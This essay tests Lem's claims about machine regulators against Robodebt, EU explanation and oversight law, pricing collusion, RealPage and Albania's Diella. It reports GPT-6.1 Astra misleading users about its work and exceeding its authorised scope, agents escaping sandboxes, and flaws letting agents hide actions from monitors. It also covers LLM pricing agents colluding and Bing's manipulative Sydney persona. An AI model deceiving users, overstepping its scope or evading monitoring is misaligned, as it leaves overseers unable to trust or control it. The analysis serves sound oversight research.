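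The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared four of corrupt conduct in March 2026. It found that one of the other two had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either person for prosecution, because criminal courts could not admit key statements from its investigation and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

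### Who needed the secrecy

Like the drinking-water plan, Robodebt depended on ignorance. Ministers who had read the advice might have rejected the proposal, and people who knew of the advice would have had good reason to refuse to pay. An Ombudsman with all the papers might have stopped the scheme more than two years earlier. So the secrecy served a function, as it must under Lem's first reason.

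But officials, not the software, kept the legal advice secret. The program divided by 26 and had no access to that advice. Holmes described the lengths to which public servants went to please ministers who wanted savings. In the Netherlands, too, it was people who misled parliament and the data protection authority. These two cases suggest Lem was right that harmful regulation tends to come with secrecy, but wrong to blame the machines for it.

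One could defend Lem by saying that a government department is itself a regulator, since both administrations were trying to keep the money lost to overpayments within limits. They told people to pay and left out information that might have led people to refuse. On this reading, regulating people towards a target tends to produce secrecy, whether a machine or a ministry does it. This defence saves Lem's reasoning but gives up his forecast, because ministries kept secrets long before they had computers.

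The Dutch software itself made it easier to keep people ignorant, because fewer people knew why a file had been chosen. Without it, the official who picked a file for inspection would know why and might tell the family or a journalist. The model chose files without giving the reviewing official a reason, so the official had none to pass on.

Neither the Dutch model nor the Australian program tests the boldest part of Lem's claim, that the governing machine would itself choose whether to inform people or keep quiet, depending on which kept the system in balance. Neither system controlled what the authorities told people. A test would need a system that decides what to tell people and learns from how they react.

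### The right to an explanation

Lem's ruling machine has to announce its intended changes, and in the story this is enough to stop the plan for the water supply. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, sets a narrower rule, under which a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

Amnesty International pointed out that this right would have served the Dutch parents badly, because it applied only to fully automated decisions. The computer approved families with low scores without human help, so they were entitled to an explanation but had nothing to complain about. An official looked at the files of families with high scores, and even trivial human involvement took the right away.

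The EU Court of Justice has since narrowed that gap. In December 2023, it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. A Dutch parent could now argue that the score was the decision, because payments stopped as soon as the model selected the application.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what people may demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step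 would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

This standard suits learned models well, because a company can meet it without understanding its own network, by changing one input, running the model again and comparing the results. In the invented Dutch example, switching the citizenship factor from foreign to Dutch lowers the score from 21 to 18, and the application passes. The same method works on a model with billions of weights, even though its developers could not describe the mechanism behind the change. People can sometimes test a system themselves. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* observes that ride-share drivers learn to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. But drivers can watch prices change all day, whereas a parent who sends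 in one application and gets no reply has almost nothing to learn from.

An explanation of this kind can be true and still mislead. A model with 30 yes-or-no factors allows 30 single changes, 435 changes of two factors and more than a billion combinations in total. Suppose that one of the foreign family's 18 other points came from an unusual number of childcare hours, and another from a recent change of address. Without those two points, its score would drop from 21 to 19. The tax authorities could truthfully say that different childcare hours and a less recent move would have changed the result, without ever mentioning citizenship. If the model is self-learning, the explanation also has to come from the version that made the decision. If the authority has not kept a copy, it can only explain what a later version would have done.

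The law also permits some secrecy. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the Court requires it to show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Regulation also lets member states restrict the right where this is necessary and proportionate to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security. A government could use this provision to keep a fraud detector's criteria secret, for the same reason that Lem's machine withholds information about the water.

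Australians had no right to an explanation under European law, but their scheme shows how much even a perfect explanation can leave out. "We divided your yearly earnings by 26" is complete, intelligible and true, and would have let many people spot the mistake in their own case. It would not have told them about the 2014 legal advice. A right to an explanation would help even less with the tooth-decay medicine. The ruling machine promotes the medicine to everyone and decides nothing about any particular person, so a couple who could not have children would have no decision to ask about.

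## Human oversight: the brake nobody knows when to pull

Lem also considered a safeguard that, unlike an explanation, comes before a decision. A board of people could stop the machine, but his fourth claim is that they would seldom know whether to do so. The European Union will soon require human overseers for AI in hiring, lending and other sensitive fields, and researchers have begun to test how well people do this job.

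### The advisory body

The safety brake works once in Lem's story, when the advisory body stops the plan to treat the drinking water. Lem expects few cases to be so clear. If the advisers stop plans too often, society falls into chaos, and if they hardly ever do, they serve no purpose.

After being stopped two or three times, Lem writes, the machine will probably develop a new strategy, such as getting people to marry late or making small families better off. If that fails, it will try something more indirect, like the tooth-decay medicine. The advisers can block only what they recognise as harmful, so over time the measures that get past them will be the ones they understand least.

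Lem also finds it "highly unclear" whose interests the advisers would represent. He thinks an American board of his day would have blocked free health care and a pension system. In this comparison, President Kennedy stands for the machine that proposed the change, and his opponents stand for the advisers who blocked it. They succeeded only until 1965, when Congress passed public health insurance for the elderly after an election had changed its membership. People affected by a company's software have no such vote over the staff who oversee it.

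### One bad decision in a hundred

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are harmful, and a reviewer sees every decision before it takes effect.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions stopped | 80 | 30 |
| Harmful decisions let through | 20 | 70 |
| Harmless decisions stopped | 495 (5%) | about 50 (0.5%) |
| Needless stops as a share of all stops | 86% | about 62% |

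The strict reviewer judges 95 percent of the harmless decisions and 80 percent of the harmful ones correctly. But 86 percent of the stops are needless, because there are 99 harmless decisions for every harmful one. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions were harmful, the same reviewer would stop 800 of them along with 450 harmless ones, and only 36 percent of the stops would be needless. So as the machine improves, a larger share of the stops is needless even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. A reviewer who has found six out of seven stops to be needless may well become lenient.

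The strict reviewer is still useful, catching 80 harmful decisions in 575 stops, whereas stopping 575 decisions at random would catch about 6. The choice between the two reviewers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The strict one prevents 50 more harmful decisions but makes 445 more needless stops, or about nine for each harmful decision prevented. Nine is acceptable if a needless stop delays a letter by a day and a harmful decision takes away a family's home. It may be too many if every stop leaves a sick person waiting for treatment. Somebody has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable, and a bank and its customers would probably choose different numbers, so Lem's question about interests comes up even when everyone agrees on the facts.

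### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for decisions about employment, creditworthiness, education and the administration of justice. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties under the Act, lists what the overseer must be able to do:

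- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The high-risk duties, postponed in 2026, start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

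These duties go further than the data protection rule that did not protect the Dutch parents. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that an employee who rubber-stamps every output is part of the process but provides no meaningful oversight, whereas Article 14 requires people to oversee the system "effectively". The people overseeing it don't have to take part in every decision, as long as they can intervene.

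The Act thus provides a brake and warns against neglecting it, but it does not identify which outputs are wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for developers and employers, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers know the danger of relying on unverified scores. An employer could answer yes to both and still have overseers who cannot recognise a bad recommendation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes over-reliance as something the provision "anticipates and cannot prevent".

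Doubts about such rules are older than the Act. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022, cited in *Humanwashing*, 2026) argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to use.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has tested oversight of hiring and lending directly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three steps:

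1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for reliability as a borrower.
2. The researchers trained models to predict the results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
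3. That summer, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers warned the professionals using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and assured those using the fair model that relying on it would not. The two groups followed their models' advice equally, but not very much. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

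The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals who decided without advice favoured women over men. This preference disappeared among those advised by the fair model, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

These overseers braked both too often and too seldom, which Lem had treated as alternatives. They rejected so much of the AI's advice that they earned no more than colleagues without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by following it completely. That is close to what Lem meant when he warned that frequent braking would make regulation "rather illusory". Yet they also let through enough of the bias to reverse the direction of the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals overrode the models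 partly to suit their own preferences, so many of the overrides had nothing to do with detecting a mistake.

The experiment was a game about sums and small payments, and people may be more careful with real applicants. It also gave participants little reason to correct the generic models, which seemed to predict better. In the hiring task, the generic model was right 91 percent of the time and the fair one 85 percent, though the researchers did not check this on separate data. They were measuring discrimination, but they paid participants for picking applicants who performed well, as many real employers do.

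Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but the predicament they described closely resembles that of Lem's advisers.

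### When people do catch mistakes

Other studies have found errors in both directions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

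Explaining the machine does not reliably help. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers report an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people who judged answers from an AI they knew to be usually, but not always, right. Giving these judges useful help was "non-trivial". They are in much the same position as the reviewer in the numerical example. Trusting the machine is a sensible habit because the machine is usually right, and the habit fails only when the machine is wrong, which is when a judge is needed.

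This evidence is limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, note that few researchers have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

Human oversight also works in some cases. The same article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over when their autonomous car was getting into danger, UK child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice, and the millions of users who spot factual errors by chatbots. In such cases people often have information the machine lacks. A driver can see the road, and a social worker may have met the family.

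Researchers at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, consider human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. Lem trusted his advisers only in clear cases, but both views can be right because there are different kinds of ambiguity. If a loan application is unclear because the applicant's income dropped last year, an employee can phone and ask why. Lem's advisers had nobody to ask about two interacting mutations.

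### Overseeing the system instead of the case

The best reply to Lem is that people who cannot judge single decisions may still be able to judge a system. The Joint Research Centre took this view of its own results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls human oversight alone insufficient and recommends shifting from individual overseers to an integrated system that addresses both human and machine biases.

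*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) works through an example in which one program transcribes job interviews and another evaluates the applicants. The main risk is that the first program makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. A recruiter who oversees the process in real time can ignore the evaluation and assess the applicant independently. "Systemic" overseers watch the results as a whole and can warn the recruiters or switch the evaluation program off. Compliance staff can also switch it off and suggest how to make it fairer.

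To see why this could work, suppose that 60 of the 100 harmful decisions in the earlier example concern a group of 500 applicants with strong accents. The program then harms 12 percent of this group and 0.4 percent of the other 9,500 applicants. A recruiter who accepted a decision about someone in the group would still be right 88 percent of the time. But a systemic overseer who investigated 200 decisions from each group would expect to find 24 harmful ones among applicants with strong accents and about one among the rest. That difference would be reason enough to stop using the program for people with strong accents, even if the overseer didn't know how it works. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault in the hospital risk score by a similar comparison.

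This reply is weaker against the ruling machine, because Lem's advisory body already oversees a whole system. It judges national policies and still does not know what to do. Systemic overseers must be able to recognise harm afterwards and compare people the machine has affected with people it has not. A chemical in the whole country's water supply would leave few unaffected people for comparison, and if a harm appeared only in the next generation, the overseers would not see any cases in time to respond.

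They must also be able to do without the machine. A company that has dismissed its recruiters cannot easily switch off the program that replaced them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that, until late 2027, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback is real.

Lem's warning about roundabout strategies remains largely untested. The models in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not learn from rejection. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks developers whether they use overseers' disagreements to update the system. A model that learned from these disagreements might learn what overseers object to rather than what harms applicants, even though such updates seem an obvious way to improve it. If overseers noticed open discrimination by gender but not a preference for hobbies more common among men, the updated model could discriminate just as much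 but draw fewer objections.

### OpenAI stops a release

OpenAI used a brake on this larger scale twice in September 2026. It paused work on its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, and on 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The company regards these as separate cases, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*.

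In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on with a task without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. Lem's machine has an extreme form of this problem because the persistence that makes it a good regulator also leads it to look for ways around the advisers.

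Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported OpenAI's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. Lem later concluded that people who check machines with other machines control nothing. That is too harsh here, because the agents found real flaws that people could then fix, although nobody can be sure which flaws they missed.

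OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 9 November OpenAI's *Safety* page announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

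A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* ("OpenAI Announces GPT-6.2 Astra"), OpenAI says the model is its first public release to reach the "High" level in its tests of the ability to speed up AI research. So the brake on GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the next release by less than two months.

These events count against a sweeping version of Lem's claim, that people with a brake never know when to use it. But Lem allowed for clear cases, and this one was easier than most. OpenAI's researchers could test the model before anyone outside depended on it, and customers still had GPT-6 Astra. Switching off a system already running an economy would have been much harder. Two stops are also little evidence of how good OpenAI's judgement is, because outsiders cannot tell how often it should have stopped a model and did not. The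 training pause came only after a model had got onto the internet.

They do not show whose interests were served by holding the model back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was in a "heated battle" with Anthropic, was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planned to go public the following year. These pressures gave it strong reasons to release a finished model, so holding one back is some evidence that safety staff had real influence. But customers do not want a model that misleads them about its work, so the company's interests and the public's largely coincided in this case.

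OpenAI bears the cost of every day that training is paused, while outsiders share the risk if a model escapes. The company decided for itself that a pause of 11 days was enough, and chose to resume training without waiting for METR and Redwood Research to verify its repairs.

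## Pricing software: competing regulators and the missing ruling machine

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it owned the model. In a market, each company controls only its own machine, and harm can come from how the machines react to one another. Lem's fifth claim is that regulators working for rival firms will do harm by succeeding at their tasks, and that this harm will encourage people to put a ruling machine above them. Pricing software is a good test of the first half of the claim. The nearest thing to the ruling machine in the second half is a virtual minister in Albania.

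### The steel mill and its rivals

Beer modelled his self-regulating steel mill on a living organism. Lem points out that an organism has only one standard of value, its own survival, if necessary at the expense of other organisms. He asks whether a mill built on this principle has the right to "devour" its competitors, and whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory if nobody needs steel any more. Beer left such questions to the board of owners.

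Lem then imagines the mill competing with the regulators of other companies. If the mill's regulator must ask a manager before every serious step, such as bankrupting a competitor when it can, it no longer regulates itself. If it doesn't have to ask, it will affect people's lives in ways its makers did not foresee. A single regulator might bring down a country's economy by "performing its set task too well", in this case by bankrupting all its competitors.

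A company could install a gentler machine that also accounts for the interests of its workers and perhaps its competitors. Lem calls this a completely different device and expects the ruthless one to produce more efficiently. A company that chose the gentler machine would presumably lose business to companies that did not, so it has little reason to choose one unless someone makes its competitors do the same.

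Lem introduces the ruling machine, which looks like a way to do that, only to show that it fails. It would program the regulators below it to obey labour law, be loyal to their competitors and end unemployment. Besides the crises and the helpless advisers, he mentions that its goals may conflict, because automation puts people out of work unless somebody also pays to retrain them.

### How two programs arrive at high prices

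Suppose two shops sell the same product and set their prices once a day. Each earns 10 a day if both charge a low price and 15 if both charge a high price. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 20 that day. The next day the other shop cuts its price too, and from then on each earns 10.

The shop that undercuts gains 5 on the first day and loses 5 on every later day. Whether this pays depends on how much later profits matter to it. Let d be the weight of tomorrow's profit compared with today's, so that profit two days ahead has the weight d², and so on. The two choices are then worth:

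- keeping the price high: 15 + 15d + 15d² + … = 15/(1 − d)
- undercutting: 20 + 10d + 10d² + … = 20 + 10d/(1 − d)

The first sum is at least as large as the second when d is at least ½. High prices can therefore last if the next period's profit counts at least half as much as this period's.

| Weight of the next day's profit (d) | Keeping the price high | Undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 26.7 |
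| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 60 |

High prices are also easier to sustain when rivals react quickly. If the second shop took two days to react, the first would earn 20 a day for two days, and high prices would last only if d were at least about 0.71. Software that checks a rival's prices every few minutes leaves almost no time to profit from a price cut.

Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers keep prices up without an agreement. A learning program can do the same although nobody has told it to collude. In one common method, Q-learning, the program keeps a table with a number for every price it could charge in every situation, such as each combination of prices the two shops charged the day before. The number estimates all the profit, present and future, that will follow from charging that price. At first the numbers mean nothing and the program tries prices at random.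 After each try it corrects the number it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit just earned + d × best estimate for the new situation)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the program learns. If d = 0.8 and the rival always answers a price cut with one of its own, the estimate for keeping the price high approaches 15 + 0.8 × 75 = 75, and the estimate for undercutting approaches 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60. The program therefore keeps its price high. Its only instruction was to earn as much as possible, and nothing in the table refers to an agreement.

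The arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but not that two programs will reach them. Each program has to learn to retaliate while the other is still changing its behaviour. Low prices can last just as well, since a shop that raised its price alone would lose customers.

### Simulations, petrol stations and language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by letting Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs usually settled on prices above the competitive level but below what a monopolist would charge. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both raised their prices again over the following rounds. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to retaliate in this way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*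 (2026) says that programs of this older kind face practical obstacles, including long training and the possibility that competitors may be able to exploit them.

Real markets are harder to study, because companies seldom reveal what software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available by 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in ways typical of software, such as much more frequent price changes. Because stations that expect higher profits may be more likely to buy software, the researchers used decisions by the stations' brands to predict which stations would adopt it.

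Margins rose by about 9 percent after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had. This pattern points to weaker competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and could not inspect it.

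Language models don't need long training in a particular market, since they already have general knowledge and take instructions in ordinary words. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Innocent-looking changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The paper attributes part of the effect to the models' tendency to avoid price wars, and reports similar results in auctions.

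*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) used a market in which companies choose how much of several goods to produce instead of setting prices. The models divided the market between them.

The effect of wording comes closest to Lem's forecasts. A shopkeeper who writes the software's instructions may not know that one phrase will lead to higher prices than another, and could find out only by trying both. But these markets were artificial, and it is unclear how often the same thing would happen among real shops with different software, different costs and new competitors.

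### One program for rival landlords

The best-known American case concerns a simpler arrangement, in which rival landlords use software from the same company. In August 2024, the federal government sued RealPage, the country's largest provider of commercial software that recommends rents for conventional apartment buildings. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used landlords' confidential records, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to their competitors. The products also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

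A landlord who fears that a competitor across the street is about to cut rents may cut first. If both landlords get advice from one model that uses vacancy data from both buildings, they have less to fear from each other, and tenants lose the benefit of the competition. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that payments to renters in a separate class action will take account of estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market.

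A federal judge approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. To recommend a rent, the software may now generally use only the landlord's own confidential data and public information. RealPage can still train its models on other landlords' data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must let landlords reject a recommendation, and any limit on price cuts must match the limit on increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. According to Mondaq, the terms run for seven years and such a settlement sets no legal precedent. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

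RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and other cases against it continue. On 15 October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords, who also deny wrongdoing. The renters' claims against RealPage are still open. About two weeks before that approval, another court refused to dismiss a case brought by several states (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). A judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date for the city's own lawsuit (Monterose, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, 2026).

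New York also passed a law to stop landlords from fixing rents through such software, but a federal court has temporarily blocked part of it, according to Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026).

### What Lem got right about competing machines

Prices went up in the simulations because each program was good at its task, not because any of them malfunctioned, and this is the mechanism Lem described. The German figures suggest that something similar happens outside simulations.

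Lem was wrong about how the harm would arise, though. He expected the machines to compete until one had bankrupted the rest, and the harm to spread from there to the whole country. These programs do harm because they stop competing, which benefits their owners and their owners' competitors while customers pay more. The government's complaint against RealPage does mention damage to competitors, but those are makers of rival software, who could not match RealPage's store of landlords' data.

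RealPage is weaker evidence for Lem's forecast than the petrol stations are, because the regulator he imagined does harm that its makers did not foresee. The US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents, and that they explained this with the saying that a rising tide lifts all ships. If that is true, they used the software to do something they already wanted to do.

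The case does show Lem's dilemma about autonomy. The Illinois Attorney General says RealPage used several strategies to get property managers to accept its recommendations automatically. The federal settlement, by contrast, allows automatic acceptance only within limits that the landlord personally sets. Lem would say that this restriction makes the software less of a regulator, and he would be right, but the government evidently considers the restriction worthwhile.

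The second half of the claim fails here. Prosecutors, judges, renters' lawyers and legislators responded to the harm, and nobody put a machine in charge of the landlords' software. Some of the new rules are built into the program, such as the matching limits on price increases and cuts, so the settlement resembles a more modest idea that Lem considered, writing labour law into each company's regulator.

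Lem's ruling machine might even have made matters worse. He lists "the principle of loyalty toward one's competitors" among the rules it would impose. He presumably meant fair dealing, but sellers who are loyal to one another don't undercut one another, and competition law exists largely to prevent that kind of cooperation. RealPage's software, as the complaint describes it, was already something like a small private ruling machine, a single program above the competitors that caused harm by advising them in ways that kept them from competing.

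The law may have more trouble with pricing programs that learn separately. The government accused RealPage and the landlords of unlawful agreements, and the settlement mainly restricts the sharing of data. Two petrol stations with separate programs could keep prices high without agreeing on anything or sharing any secrets. In *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information*, the head of the government's antitrust division said that competing companies "must make independent pricing decisions", and the two stations would formally meet that standard. Fish and colleagues conclude that language models that set prices pose unique challenges for regulation. If existing law cannot deal with such programs, governments may want software to monitor prices across a market, but that software would still be far from a machine that governs the others.

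### A minister made of software

The most literal appointment of a machine to economic office came in September 2025, when Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as minister for public procurement. He called it "transparent, incorruptible, and constitutional", according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, while the opposition called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, but the government gave no details of how people would oversee it, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

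Diella's job turned out to be much smaller, or at least much slower to start. MIR Online reported that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella alone. The Czech weekly Respekt, in *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí* ("A Minister without a Body and without Emotions"), writes that Diella already assesses tenders as well as advising citizens. But an undated notice by the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* ("Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement"), lists the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn.

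In November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralised procurement, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Albeu reported in *Rama on the new procurement model* that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, so that bidders no longer have to collect paperwork. These are clerical and advisory tasks, and the government would be unlikely to have announced them as an innovation if Diella had been awarding every contract for a year.

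On 17 November Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* ("Public Procurement with a New Virtual Assistant"), says Gjoni will appear soon. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama promised that losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand, and that decisions would not stay closed off on Diella's screen. Such a process would be the opposite of a black box, but so far Rama has only promised it.

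People control Diella, and critics distrust those people more than the software. The Albanian news site 24 Orë relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella is under investigation for rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* ("Albania: The Diella Scam, an AI to Hide Corruption"), calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. If the accusation is right, officials were hiding behind a machine that decided very little. Lem imagined almost the reverse, a government whose human members no longer understood what their machine was doing.

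Even with all the powers Rama first announced, Diella would not have been a ruling machine. It would have chosen the state's suppliers, but it would have had no authority over the software they use and no responsibility for balancing the economy.

### Many machines and no ruler

Lem expected the harm done by separate regulators to push power upwards into one machine. So far, power has mostly stayed with the companies that buy the software. One reason is that a company can easily say what it wants from a pricing program: higher profits, which go to the company that pays for it. Nobody can give the regulator of a whole economy such a simple target. Its goals quickly conflict, as in Lem's own example of automation and unemployment, and a government would have to settle such conflicts before it could program anything.

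A pricing program can also work from just one seller's records and the prices that rivals publish. The ruling machine would need inside information from every company it governed, which competition law is designed to keep separate. The US Department of Justice based its settlement partly on the principle that firms should not set prices using their competitors' confidential data. A state could exempt its own machine from such rules, but companies would have good reason to withhold or falsify their records.

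Lem probably also started from a misleading example. In Beer's mill a single "brain" controls the whole plant, so it was natural to imagine a larger brain controlling several mills. Modern companies usually buy separate programs for prices, hiring, credit and deliveries, often from different suppliers, and no single program runs a whole company.

This does not mean that power is spread evenly. North Carolina alleges that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The experiments with different wordings suggest that if thousands of shops handed their pricing to the same language model, a small change by its developer could shift prices in many markets at once. The developer would have no mandate to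 govern those markets and might not know it had affected them. A shopkeeper who saw a competitor's prices rise could easily assume the competitor had decided to raise them.

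## AI agents and the revolt Lem ruled out

In Lem's view, people who fear rebellious machines imagine that machines think like humans. In his sixth claim, he denies that anyone will build artificial people, that thinking machines will rise up like medieval demons, and that anyone intends to replace humans in civilisation as a whole.

Lem did allow that complex machines might develop an unhuman "personality" and bring dangers that nobody could yet imagine. Any new danger will seem to confirm the warning about dangers, so he deserves no credit for foreseeing a particular event. But the warning does show that he never promised thinking machines would be safe.

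### Company for sale

Taken literally, Lem's forecast about artificial people has held. He meant an electronic brain that nobody could tell from a living one, and no such thing exists. Companies train chatbots on text and do not try to copy anybody's brain.

His reason has held up less well, because many people turn out to want something like an artificial person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence to AI, observes that the average person cannot easily get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, but that developers can make AI systems that supply them. The paper reports a rise in dedicated AI romantic partners and a growing number of people who describe general-purpose models as close friends. Some users are also trying to reduce the stigma around these relationships.

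Lem went wrong by considering only what scientists would find worth doing. His nuclear physicist has no interest in making gold because it would not advance physics. But companies build what they can sell, and people pay for conversation and sympathy even if neither advances cybernetics. Some customers are satisfied with a companion program that imitates only the part of a person that shows in conversation.

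Something like a personality has also appeared. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered a character that called itself Sydney and was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data for later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

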